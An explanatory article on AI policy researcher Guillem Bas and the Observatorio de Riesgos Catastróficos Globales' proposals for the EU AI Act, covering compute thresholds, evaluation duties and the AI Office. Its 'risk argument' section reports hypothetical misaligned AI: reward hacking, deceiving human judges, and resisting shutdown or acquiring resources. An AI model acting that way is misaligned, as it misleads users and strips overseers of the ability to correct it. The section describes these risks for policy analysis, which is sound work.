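# Guillem Bas on the EU AI Act and catastrophic-risk policy

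## Who is Guillem Bas, and why does ORCG work on AI?

Guillem Bas is an AI policy researcher who has written about the European Union's AI Act, the first comprehensive law on artificial intelligence. Bas did that work for the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG), an organisation that studies global dangers such as pandemics, nuclear winter and advanced AI, and presents policy proposals to governments in Spain and Latin America. During the negotiations over the Act, Bas argued that its strictest rules should apply to the developers of the most capable AI models. The final law includes such rules, though they follow Bas's proposals more closely on some points than on others.

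Bas studied international relations at the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya and took a master's degree in security and technology at the National School of Political Science and Public Administration, according to an undated speaker biography on Meetup, an events site. The biography is probably an early one, since it uses ORCG's first name, Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, and describes Bas as responsible for "Policy Transfer" there. Bas's profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do the most good with limited resources, is also undated and gives the title AI Policy Lead at ORCG. Bas's dated posts on the forum run from 27 April 2023 to 30 April 2025. The last is a fundraising appeal signed with five ORCG colleagues, so Bas was at ORCG in the spring of 2025, but it is uncertain whether Bas is still there in December 2026.

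### How ORCG came to AI

ORCG dates its start to February 2023. A month later, Sevilla, Garcia and colleagues (2023) announced in *Introducing the new Riesgos Catastróficos Globales team* that they had hired people to look for cost-effective projects in food security, pandemic detection and AI regulation. The team planned to spend its limited funds on food security during a nuclear winter, the long cold that would follow if smoke from a nuclear war blocked the sun, and to take up the other two fields if donations allowed.

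ORCG soon took up AI. On 27 April 2023 it published a report on Argentina's food supply in the event of reduced sunlight, and on the same day Bas posted a set of proposals for AI regulation in Spain. Two years later, ORCG's priorities had reversed. In its April 2025 appeal, ORCG said it had secured funds for its AI governance projects but might have to end all its other work. It asked donors for at least $55,000 within a month to decide whether that work could continue.

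Some of ORCG's AI funding came from Longview Philanthropy, which supported its part in drafting the Code of Practice, a voluntary EU document on how providers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. Open Philanthropy also granted $212,510 over two years for a website on AI risk scenarios, according to its grant notice, *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales AI Risk Explorer*. Donors' willingness to fund AI work, along with ORCG's own ranking of dangers, probably helped make AI a priority.

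### Why Spain looked like an opening

ORCG describes itself as a science diplomacy organisation. It writes briefings for officials and puts them in touch with experts. Its theory of change for its work in 2024, *Teoría de Cambio del Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales*, sets out how these activities are supposed to produce the outcome it wants. The plan starts from comparative advantage. Most organisations that work on global catastrophic risk are in English-speaking countries or in central and northern Europe, so a newcomer in Latin America or Spain should find opportunities that nobody else has taken. Argentina and Uruguay, for example, could probably still feed their people after a nuclear winter. Spain's advantage was its place in the negotiations over AI.

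From there, ORCG gets a risk onto an institution's agenda, explains it to the officials concerned, gets proposals written into laws or national plans, checks whether anyone carries them out, and finally helps the policy spread to other countries. This last step is called policy transfer, which was also the name of Bas's early job.

In *Gestión de riesgos de la inteligencia artificial en España* (2023), Riesgos Catastróficos Globales pointed to two opportunities in Spain. One was the presidency of the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate and vote on European laws. Spain would hold it from July to December 2023, when the final talks on the AI Act were due, and this might give its views extra weight. ORCG, which depends on good relations with governments, later judged that Spain's commitment to regulating general-purpose models and its mediation between the other governments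 and the Parliament had been crucial to the deal.

The other opening was Spain's regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme in which companies test AI systems against the rules before or as they apply. The Spanish government and the European Commission had presented it in June 2022 as the EU's first AI sandbox. *Proposals for the AI Regulatory Sandbox in Spain*, which Bas posted in April 2023, argues for using it to test more than the Act required. Experts in the young field of AI governance did not agree on what worked, and a small, controlled programme could help them find out with few resources. Spain would also report its results every year to the Commission and a board of national regulators, so other member states could copy whatever succeeded.

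ORCG was counting on the "Brussels effect", the spread of EU rules through market power, to carry the results beyond Europe. Europe is too large and rich a market for big companies to ignore, so they have reason to build products that satisfy European law, and they may then sell the same products everywhere. ORCG got the idea of applying this to AI from a 2022 study by Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung. If the effect holds for AI, someone who improves a Spanish trial can improve European practice, and in turn the AI systems that people use in Mexico or the United States.

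This chain has many steps, and any of them could fail. Other member states may ignore the Spanish results. Companies will only apply European standards worldwide if making one product costs them less than making two, and they can also keep a product out of Europe. ORCG had at least started on the early steps. Ibán García del Blanco, a Spanish Socialist member of the European Parliament, wrote the foreword to the Spain report in September 2023, while the talks were under way. The foreword is good evidence of access but weak evidence of influence.

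A reader of the April 2023 post raised a more basic doubt, that the Act was "somewhat irrelevant to AGI stuff". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of what people can do. The post contains a partial answer, which is that regulators who learn to manage small risks well will have a basis for handling complex ones, including catastrophic ones. Whether that basis is enough depends on what the catastrophic risks are.

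### The risk argument

The Spain report contains ORCG's fullest early case for worrying about AI. It starts with the speed of progress, citing a 2019 survey of more than 300 researchers who on average gave even odds of human-level AI by 2036. "Human-level" here meant machines that could together do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the average person in 2019.

Riesgos Catastróficos Globales reviewed the literature and consulted experts, then sorted the risks of AI into two groups. Adversarial risks come from an identifiable agent whose actions lead directly to harm. The agent may be a government, particularly an authoritarian one, a criminal or terrorist group, or an AI system that pursues its own goals against human interests. The organisation singled out such AI systems as an unprecedented source of danger. Structural risks come from the spread of AI through society and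 don't require an attacker.

On the adversarial side the report covers three threats:

- Cyberattacks and other unauthorised access. The organisation's examples include the 2023 attack on the Hospital Clínic in Barcelona, whose data a criminal group held for ransom. Language models can make such crimes cheaper, for instance by tailoring fraudulent emails to each victim.
- The development of strategic technologies, from autonomous weapons to chemical and biological ones. In one experiment, researchers in the private sector built a model that generated 40,000 potentially lethal toxic molecules in under six hours. A peaceful breakthrough could also be dangerous if a single country or company monopolised it, and the example here is nuclear fusion.
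- The manipulation of users, through persuasion that draws on what a system knows about each person.

The structural risks are mass job losses, a concentration of wealth in the large AI developers, amplified bias, "epistemic insecurity" (people can no longer tell reliable information from unreliable), and the handover of critical decisions and infrastructure to automated systems.

The same kind of harm can be adversarial or structural. False information is an adversarial risk when a government spreads it on purpose, and a structural one when there is so much machine-made text that nobody knows what to trust. The distinction helps in choosing a remedy. ORCG thinks audits should look for dangers that arise from the AI system itself, while red teaming, in which testers act as attackers to find a model's flaws, should also anticipate what malicious people might do with it. When ORCG later explained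 in its theory of change why AI belongs among the global catastrophic risks, it relied on adversarial risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, manipulation, and systems that might one day cause a catastrophe autonomously.

That last possibility is the hardest to believe, and it gets the most attention in the report. It concerns future systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their surroundings well enough to act strategically. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls these "APS" systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Such a system is misaligned if it acts competently but in a way its developers did not intend. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales gave three reasons why this could happen and be hard to contain.

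The developers may specify the goal badly. Many AI systems learn by reinforcement, which means they receive a reward for good behaviour and adjust to get more of it. A system can then discover a trick that earns the reward without doing what the developers wanted. For example, a system trained to make money on the stock market might learn to manipulate the market for profit unless its developers spell out which conduct is illegal.

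A system can also fail when conditions change. It may behave perfectly during training while pursuing a goal slightly different from the intended one, because both goals lead to the same actions there. Suppose developers want a language model to give correct answers, and people reward the answers they judge to be correct. The model might instead learn to give answers that people *believe* are correct. Nobody can see the difference as long as the judges are right, but once the model faces questions on which people are easily fooled, deceiving them would serve the model's goal.

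All this would matter less if people could always switch a misaligned system off. The report describes instrumental goals, which are intermediate steps that help with almost any final goal. One is staying in operation. A system can't achieve anything once it is shut down, so a capable enough system might try to prevent its own shutdown whatever its task. Other instrumental goals are acquiring money or computing power and improving its own abilities.

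In 2023 the evidence for these ideas was uneven. Researchers had documented many systems that exploited loopholes in their rewards, so the organisation had good reason to call misaligned behaviour a plausible result of common training methods. Its example of instrumental goals was an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated space with blocks and ramps. The agents learned to take control of these objects in order to win, although nobody had rewarded them directly for using them. The experiment shows that control over resources can emerge as a means to an end, but this behaviour is far from resisting shutdown, and the organisation itself called the case innocuous.

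### The AI Act, from uses to models

The first draft of the AI Act had little to do with such systems. For years European policymakers had relied largely on industry to regulate itself through non-binding ethics codes, and the scholarly chapter *The European Union's AI Act* describes the Act as part of a "legal turn". The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published its proposal on 21 April 2021. It classified the risk of AI systems by their use, as unacceptable, high, limited or minimal. It banned a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. High-risk systems were those for sensitive areas such as education, employment, policing and border control. Their providers would have to identify the foreseeable risks, reduce them to an acceptable level, and stop development or deployment if they could not.

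A model like GPT-4 fits badly into this scheme. It can draft a job advertisement, tutor a pupil or write computer code, but the proposal based its main duties on how a system is used and contained little about the underlying model. After ChatGPT made such models famous, the European Parliament added a new Article 28b to its draft of June 2023, with duties for the providers of *foundation models*, AI models trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. Bas preferred to apply the strictest rules to a narrower group, *frontier models*, which are highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous to public safety.

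The Parliament, the Council and the Commission then settled the final text in a trilogue, a closed negotiation between the three institutions, and announced a political agreement on 9 December 2023. The adopted Act uses the term *general-purpose AI models* for roughly what the Parliament had called foundation models. It places its heaviest duties on those with *systemic risk*, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. One criterion for identifying them is *training compute*, the total number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). ORCG welcomed this approach in its *Retrospective of our contribution to the EU AI Act*, from early 2024, and said that it had contributed information to it.

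The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The duties for providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. The Commission, whose AI Office supervises these models, has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. In May 2026, the law firm CMS reported in *Governance, Standards & Ethics* that a political agreement had been reached on the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act.

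### Bas's main texts

Bas's writing follows these stages closely. The sandbox proposals of April 2023 respond to the Commission's draft and do not address the Parliament's amendments. The 2024 journal article, *The EU AI Act*, covers the Parliament's draft. In it, Bas, Claudette Salinas, Roberto Tinoco and Jaime Sevilla judged the draft's rules for foundation models generally adequate, but too loosely defined in some areas and lacking in others.

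Bas alone signed the position paper for the trilogue and the note on how to define highly capable AI. The Spain report is credited to ORCG, although Bas was one of five people who announced it on the forum.

| Text | Date | Authorship |
|---|---|---|
| *Proposals for the AI Regulatory Sandbox in Spain* | 27 April 2023 | Posted under Bas's name |
| *A survey of concrete risks derived from Artificial Intelligence* | 8 June 2023 | Posted under Bas's name; the organisation's research |
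| *Gestión de riesgos de la inteligencia artificial en España* | June 2023 | The organisation |
| Position paper on the AI Act trilogue | 2023 | Bas alone |
| Note on the definition of highly capable AI | By early 2024 | Bas alone |
| *The EU AI Act*, in the journal *Inteligencia Artificial* | 5 January 2024 | Bas and colleagues |
| *Compute for Good*, on Europe's public supercomputers | 2024 | Bas with co-authors |

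## Which AI models did Bas want the law to single out?

Bas wanted the AI Act to put the most capable foundation models in their own tier, and wanted regulators to identify them, at least at first, by the amount of computation used to train them. *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI* explains how this could work. The note is undated, but the latest events it mentions are from the end of October 2023, so Bas probably wrote it during the last weeks of the trilogue.

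The proposal addressed two complaints about the Parliament's Article 28b, which applied to every foundation model. Bas found its requirements too vague and too weak for the most capable models, while others thought parts of it too burdensome for small providers. Under a separate tier, the law could impose stricter requirements, including tests by outside experts, on only a handful of large developers. Spain, as president of the Council, had already suggested a category of "very capable foundation models". The idea had broad support in the talks, but doubts remained about how to define the category.

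### Why training compute?

Training compute helps regulators predict what a model will be able to do. Bas cited a 2023 analysis by the researcher David Owen, who found a strong correlation between the compute used to train a model and its performance.

Developers can also measure it, and there are two main methods. One starts from the model's architecture. During training, data passes through the network again and again, so the total is the number of passes multiplied by the number of operations in each. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gave a simple version of this calculation:

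C = 6 × N × D

C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the network's adjustable values) active in each pass, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%.

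The other method starts from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, by the share of that speed they actually reach (usually 30% to 40%, according to Bas) and by the training time. As an illustrative example, suppose a developer uses 25,000 chips with a peak speed of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, at 35% utilisation, for 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds:

25,000 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

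Bas took the same estimate for GPT-4 from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models. The match doesn't show that the method is accurate, because OpenAI reportedly used about 25,000 chips for GPT-4 and Epoch AI also based its estimate on hardware and training time.

Bas thought outside auditors might struggle to use the architecture method because developers may refuse to reveal the details. With the hardware method, auditors could examine the project's budget and the chips' usage logs, then compare them with the size of the model and its training data. Surprisingly good results from little reported compute might suggest false reporting. Erben and colleagues later recommended that developers report both estimates, which differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average in the models they examined.

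Authorities could also check with the companies that supply the computing power. Large clusters of chips take up space and use a lot of electricity, and only a few firms make the best chips or rent out enough of them to train a frontier model. Bas suggested that cloud companies verify who their customers are and keep records of training runs above the threshold. But most of this infrastructure is outside the EU, so European authorities would need other governments to cooperate. Erben and colleagues also considered it still unclear whether the adopted Act gives authorities the legal power to get the data.

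### Where to draw the line

In *RCG Position Paper*, written for the trilogue in October, Bas (2023) suggested an initial threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP and counted seven existing models above it. The note uses the same threshold but lists nine models from seven organisations, including GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Baidu's Ernie 3.0 Titan.

Bas also considered 10²³ FLOP and rejected it. That threshold would have covered around twenty more models, most of them less relevant to severe risks, and would have been harder to enforce. One of the twenty was BLOOM, an open-source model whose developers probably could not have afforded the strictest duties. Bas still wanted to be cautious, because models can become more capable after release as users find better prompts and developers add tools, train the model further or connect it to other AI systems.

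ORCG had earlier chosen a threshold ten times as high. In the version of its Spain report with the September 2023 foreword, it proposed audits, red teaming and stricter risk management for systems trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. The English edition, Riesgos Catastróficos Globales' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management in Spain* (2023), is dated June and has the same figure, so it was probably in the report from the start. The organisation estimated that only GPT-4 exceeded it. Bas did not explain the lower figure in October. Perhaps a tier meant for a handful of providers needed a threshold that more than one of them had crossed.

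The United States set an even higher general reporting threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP, in a presidential order of October 2023. The order set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The cluster in the worked example illustrates how far apart these thresholds are.

| Threshold | Use in 2023 | Time the example cluster needs to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | Bas's rejected lower option; US threshold for biological models | 10 hours |
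| 10²⁴ FLOP | Bas's suggested starting point | 4 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | ORCG's figure in the Spain report | 42 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | US general reporting threshold | 14 months |

### Why Bas wanted no number in the law

Bas meant 10²⁴ as a starting value for regulators. He did not want any number in the Act itself because a fixed threshold would soon be outdated, mainly because developers keep finding training methods that get the same performance from less compute. He cited a forthcoming study that estimated that the compute language models need for a given level of performance halves every 5 to 13 months.

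If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every *h* months, after *t* months it falls to 2^(−*t*/*h*) of the original amount. Performance that required 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2023 would, three years later, require about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the halving time is 13 months, and only about 7 × 10²² if it is 5 months. A developer could then stay far below the threshold while matching a model that was once just above it. These figures assume that the old rate has continued, and the range is so wide that a regulator could not simply write a schedule of reductions into the law.

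Bas also thought the threshold should fall as hardware gets cheaper, since the computing speed a dollar buys doubles every two to three years. This is a weaker reason for lowering it, because cheaper chips let more developers reach a given threshold but don't make a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP any more capable.

The threshold could also rise to stay near the state of the art. As people learn what existing models can do and how to manage their risks, regulators can give those models less attention, though Bas did not want them to stop watching altogether.

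Bas therefore proposed a definition without a specific number. A very capable foundation model would be one with "a wide range of high capabilities resulting from a resource-intensive training process". The Commission would set benchmarks and thresholds to make this wording precise, after consulting bodies such as the AI Office and its own Joint Research Centre. This definition, unlike the position paper's, does not mention public safety.

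### Criteria other than compute

Compute predicts some individual abilities poorly, and on a few tasks models get worse as compute increases. Bas thought regulators might eventually need other criteria as well, but had objections to all of them.

Benchmarks, which are standard tests of performance, arguably give the most accurate picture of a model. But they are hard to compare uniformly, and models soon reach the top scores. Developers could also train a model to do badly on a test to avoid stricter rules. Bas advised against adopting benchmarks at that point but wanted the law to let regulators use them later.

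The number of users is a poor measure of how dangerous a system is, although it indicates how many people an accident might affect. Access to tools matters more for risk, because a model that can use the internet can do things it could not do alone. Regulators learn how many users a model has and which tools it can use only after release, and they would have to monitor every product built on the model to keep track of the tools. Bas took this as a reason to set the compute threshold lower from the start.

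Dangerous training data is a criterion for singling out narrow systems, such as those for drug discovery or for finding software flaws. These systems can be risky with far less compute than a frontier model uses, and one generated 40,000 potentially lethal molecules. Bas suggested that their developers report the size and nature of their datasets, particularly any with biological sequences or cyberattacks. But inspectors may be unable to examine a huge dataset, developers may not want to share it, and some of these systems fall outside the Act's high-risk categories.

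### What the Act adopted

The Act puts a general-purpose model in its systemic-risk tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has them if its training compute is above 10²⁵ FLOP. Bas advised against putting a number in the law, and this threshold is ten times the one Bas suggested. It matches ORCG's figure in the Spain report.

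The Commission can change this threshold through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation that can amend parts of a law. It could also add other thresholds, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The Act's explanatory text, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons for an adjustment. Bas had named both, but they were familiar ideas among researchers by then, so the resemblance is weak evidence that Bas or ORCG influenced the text.

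A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. The provider can then argue that the model does not belong in the tier. The Commission can also add models below the threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII such as the number of parameters, dataset size, number of users and access to tools.

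This is a sensible place for the criteria that Bas considered unready. Regulators only learn the number of users after release, but that matters less if they are making an individual decision after release anyway. The narrow systems that worried Bas remain outside this tier, however, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model requires "significant generality", which a dangerous chemistry model may lack. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to turn this definition into measurable tests in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*.

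The Commission also used 10²³ FLOP in its July 2025 guidelines, but as a rough indication that a model is general-purpose at all. The Joint Research Centre (2025) reported that work by its pool of outside experts had informed those guidelines.

### How many models are above the threshold?

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably used at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and another 22 that it could not confidently rule out. Its newest entries are from mid-2025, so the number in December 2026 is almost certainly higher. Compute is also harder to verify from outside than Bas's note suggests, because many developers publish too little to calculate it directly. Epoch AI often had to infer it from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

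Erben and colleagues thought the threshold would catch too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They recommended raising it to 10²⁶ FLOP, reviewing it twice a year and aiming to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. One of their options was to set it automatically at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so that rule would have set the threshold at 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

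Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose, so this advice need not conflict with the calculation above, in which algorithmic progress calls for a lower threshold. Regulators would have to lower it to keep catching every model as capable as GPT-4. They would have to raise it to keep catching only the leading models, because the training compute of notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. The Act compares a model with "the most advanced" ones, which favours raising the threshold, as does Bas's view that older models deserve less attention. The study is not independent support for Bas, because Jaime Sevilla, one of its authors, also wrote the 2024 journal article with Bas, and the study's authors thank Bas for feedback.

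Raising the compute threshold once would not be enough for long either. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would be trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

The Commission has been slow to act on this. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, but the Commission had put off work on the systemic-risk criteria. Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one.

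### Is compute a good proxy for risk?

Critics object to using compute as the measure, wherever the threshold is set. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* argues that compute is not the same as capability and that capability is not the same as risk. Cohere develops language models, so it has an interest in how governments regulate them, but both points are correct. The think tank CERRE (2025) criticised the Act's one-dimensional thresholds for departing from technologically neutral regulation, which would judge systems by their use and context.

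Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler replied to this kind of objection in a 2024 paper, *Training Compute Thresholds*, arguing that compute is currently the most suitable metric for finding models that deserve further scrutiny. They saw it as a first filter that a regulator can apply early and easily, before using closer tests to decide how dangerous a model is. Bas held much the same view, and wrote in the position paper that compute thresholds should only be part of a more nuanced framework.

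This is a good answer as long as somebody carries out the closer tests. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff. The list of models for them to cover already had about that many entries in mid-2025. The filter can also miss models, and the Commission can only designate those it notices.

Changes in how developers build models make such misses more likely. Erben and colleagues pointed to OpenAI's o1, which gains ability by computing for longer when it answers a question. Training compute doesn't include that extra computation. They also described a small model that went from 45% to 68% on a mathematics benchmark after extra training that used about 2% as much compute as its original training. If developers could keep making large gains on old models with so little extra compute, training compute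 would stop working as an early warning. Erben and colleagues saw no sign of this in 2025, since the leading developers were still using more compute every year.

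## What duties did Bas want for developers, and what did the law adopt?

Bas's views on what the law should require of developers above the compute threshold come mostly from the co-written journal article on the Parliament's draft and from Bas's own position paper of October 2023. The adopted Act covers most of the same subjects, but it doesn't require developers to have outsiders test their models, and its AI Office is part of the Commission, whereas Bas wanted an independent agency.

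### Gaps in the Parliament's draft

Bas and colleagues compared the draft with the policies researchers were recommending for frontier models. Specialists widely supported those policies. In a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, 98% favoured audits, red teaming and risk assessments before release, and 78% wanted developers to register large training runs in advance.

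The draft laid a basis for reporting large training runs but did not explicitly require it. Providers would have had to enter their models in a public database and record computing power and training time in their technical documentation, but they could leave the compute figures out of the database. The adopted Act goes further. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists notifying the Commission among the duties for models with systemic risk.

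Bas and colleagues considered the draft's rules on assessment appropriate but insufficient and undefined. Article 28b mentioned model evaluation "with the involvement of independent experts" only as an example of how a provider might reach "appropriate levels" of safety and predictability. The draft required a conformity assessment, a formal check against the law's requirements, for high-risk systems but not for foundation models. Bas and colleagues feared that the duties would become mere recommendations.

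The drafters had reason to be vague, since methods for auditing foundation models were still immature. The article accepts that developers may be best placed to design the tests while no dedicated institution exists. But careful testing takes time and money. If each developer decides how much to do, one that does less can release its model sooner, which gives its competitors a reason to cut their own testing. Bas and colleagues suggested putting high-level duties in the law and letting technical standards supply the details as experience accumulated.

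The draft was weakest on control after release, where it asked providers for little more than instructions for the companies that would build on their models. Bas and colleagues thought this overlooked how quickly a foundation model can reach a huge number of users, and how easily some of them might alter it. The draft also gave developers a reason not to prevent alterations, because a system's original provider lost its legal responsibilities when someone else substantially modified it. National authorities could order a dangerous system off the market, but that would be hard if its developer had no way to monitor or withdraw it.

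Bas and colleagues also expected the law to need constant revision. The Commission's 2020 plans were already inadequate for frontier models, and Bas and colleagues thought the final Act would probably become outdated too. They recommended "experimentalist governance", in which lawmakers treat every rule as incomplete and keep correcting it. The draft had some tools for this, such as annexes the Commission could update and annual reports from regulatory sandboxes.

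Making a law easy to update also makes it easy to weaken. The article quotes the legal scholar Pablo Ibáñez Colomo, who concluded from the history of European telecoms regulation that rules last when authorities credibly commit to them. The Act's first major revision, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026. It postpones the duties for high-risk systems and simplifies paperwork for smaller companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It also bans systems that generate non-consensual intimate material, a change closer to the updates Bas and colleagues had in mind.

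### Who should test the models?

In the position paper *AI Act Trilogue* (2023), Bas asked the negotiators to explicitly require independent evaluation of frontier models. Evaluators would test for dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or replicating without human help, and for any tendency to cause extreme harm. They would also have to anticipate what a model might do after further training or as part of an autonomous agent. Red teams would look for flaws. Bas wanted outsiders to do all this because developers have a conflict of interest when they judge their own products.

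Article 55 of the adopted Act makes evaluation compulsory for models with systemic risk. Providers must use standardised, state-of-the-art methods and document their adversarial testing, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page. Unlike the Parliament's draft, the article doesn't mention independent experts. The think tank Centre for Future Generations, in *The EU AI Act: Regulatory Exemplar or Cautionary Tale?*, called the lack of third-party oversight a loophole. Companies test their own models and report the results. If they do this badly, the AI Office can demand access for an outside evaluation.

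The 2025 Code of Practice partly closes the loophole. Under the Code, signatories should have qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model, or if they search early and still can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a lot because the field is so young. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on an AI Office workshop about the qualifications and independence these evaluators need.

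The Code is also voluntary. Most leading Western developers signed it, but Meta did not, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026). Companies that don't sign must show the Commission that they comply in another adequate way, and Article 55 doesn't require this to include outside evaluators.

The Commission can also evaluate models itself. A regulation in force since 10 August 2026 sets out how providers must grant access and how the Commission appoints independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. Before its enforcement powers began, the Commission had to rely on companies' cooperation. The Next Web reported that Anthropic agreed to share its Mythos model only in June, after the EU had been asking for months. A provider that blocks an evaluation now risks a fine for that alone. However,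 the Commission decides when to use this power, whereas Bas wanted an independent evaluation of every frontier model.

### Managing risks before and after release

Bas wanted providers to assess risks throughout a model's life, from design to deployment, and to reduce them until the remaining risk was "reasonably judged to be acceptable". Bas suggested borrowing techniques from other safety-critical industries, such as the fishbone method, which works backwards from a risk to its possible causes. The paper also pointed to responsible scaling policies, under which a developer commits to pausing if a model shows dangerous capabilities that its protective measures can't yet handle.

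Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks from the development, marketing and use of their models, but it does not define an acceptable level of risk or specify when to pause. The risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyberattacks, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Much the same dangers led ORCG to work on AI. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* compared the Act with nine kinds of malicious use and found that it does not directly cover biological and chemical weapons or deliberately created rogue AI. Only the general duties on risk management and incident reporting apply to these, so protection against them depends largely on how well providers carry out those duties.

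Bas wanted later standards to set the "level of diligence" for risk assessment. He also wanted evaluations to follow standard methods, so that the results depend as little as possible on the evaluator's discretion. Under the Act, a provider that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. ORCG took part in drafting the Code, but no submission by Bas or ORCG has been found, nor has any work by Bas for JTC 21, the AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC.

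Bas also proposed a compliance function, with specific roles within each company responsible for following the law. The Code contains a more detailed version. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), signatories must allocate responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and give those responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

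Bas recommended that providers release models gradually and keep control of them afterward, for example by offering them only through an online interface. Providers would check who their customers were, monitor use and keep logs. Some leading companies already stored inputs and outputs for 30 to 90 days to look for misuse. If something went wrong, providers could restrict certain users or features, or shut the model down.

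Article 55 requires providers to track serious incidents, report them and protect their models against cyberattacks. It does not mention gradual release, customer checks or logs. ORCG welcomed the rules on incidents, but the duty to report applies only after an incident has happened, while most of the safeguards Bas proposed were meant to prevent incidents or catch them early.

Bas also wanted *joint and several liability*, which would let an injured person claim full damages from either the original developer or a company that modified the model. This would give the original developer a reason to stay involved and help reassess the modified version. The Act's duties for model providers contain no such rule. Article 53 does require developers to explain their models' capabilities and limitations to the companies that build on them, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page.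 Someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only in exceptional cases, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The original developer therefore usually keeps its duties under the Act, although this doesn't determine who pays for any damage.

### Open models and the burden on developers

The adopted law follows Bas most closely on open models, which anyone can download and modify. Bas wanted no exemption for frontier open models. A developer can't withdraw a model once people have copied it, so the developer has to be especially sure before release that the model is safe. The Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if they pose systemic risk. The Council's and Parliament's drafts already covered open-source models, so Bas was defending an existing position.

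The main objection to strict duties was the burden on developers and open research. The Centre for Future Generations noted that some people saw the final Act as the end of Europe's technology sector. Bas replied that the separate tier spares smaller providers. Open models below the frontier would be exempt from the strictest duties. Bas valued these models because outside researchers can use them to find flaws in training data and study how AI systems work internally. Large collaborations can also build on them without depending on wealthy companies.

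This reply is convincing for small companies as long as the tier stays small. If the compute threshold doesn't rise, cheaper computing will bring more small companies into the tier. The reply is less convincing for open research. Safety researchers also have reasons to study the most capable models, and strict duties could discourage developers from releasing those openly. Bas accepted that drawback because the developer of an open model can do little after an accident.

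### An AI Office inside the Commission

Bas supported the Parliament's plan to create an AI Office as a separate legal entity. The office would set the thresholds for frontier models, coordinate evaluations and assess large-scale risks. Bas argued that a well-resourced agency could deal with developers and foreign governments more effectively than the board of national representatives that the Commission and the Council had proposed.

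The Act instead defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission and treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. The Centre for Future Generations thought the Office looked like "a rebranding of existing units". It also reported that private companies paid up to ten times as much for technical staff. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety in 2026.

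Independence might matter most when enforcement has political consequences. The Commission also conducts the EU's trade policy, and The Next Web reported that President Trump had threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google in July 2026. With an independent agency, the officials deciding on a fine would not belong to the institution that negotiates over tariffs, though the agency could not remove the threat itself.

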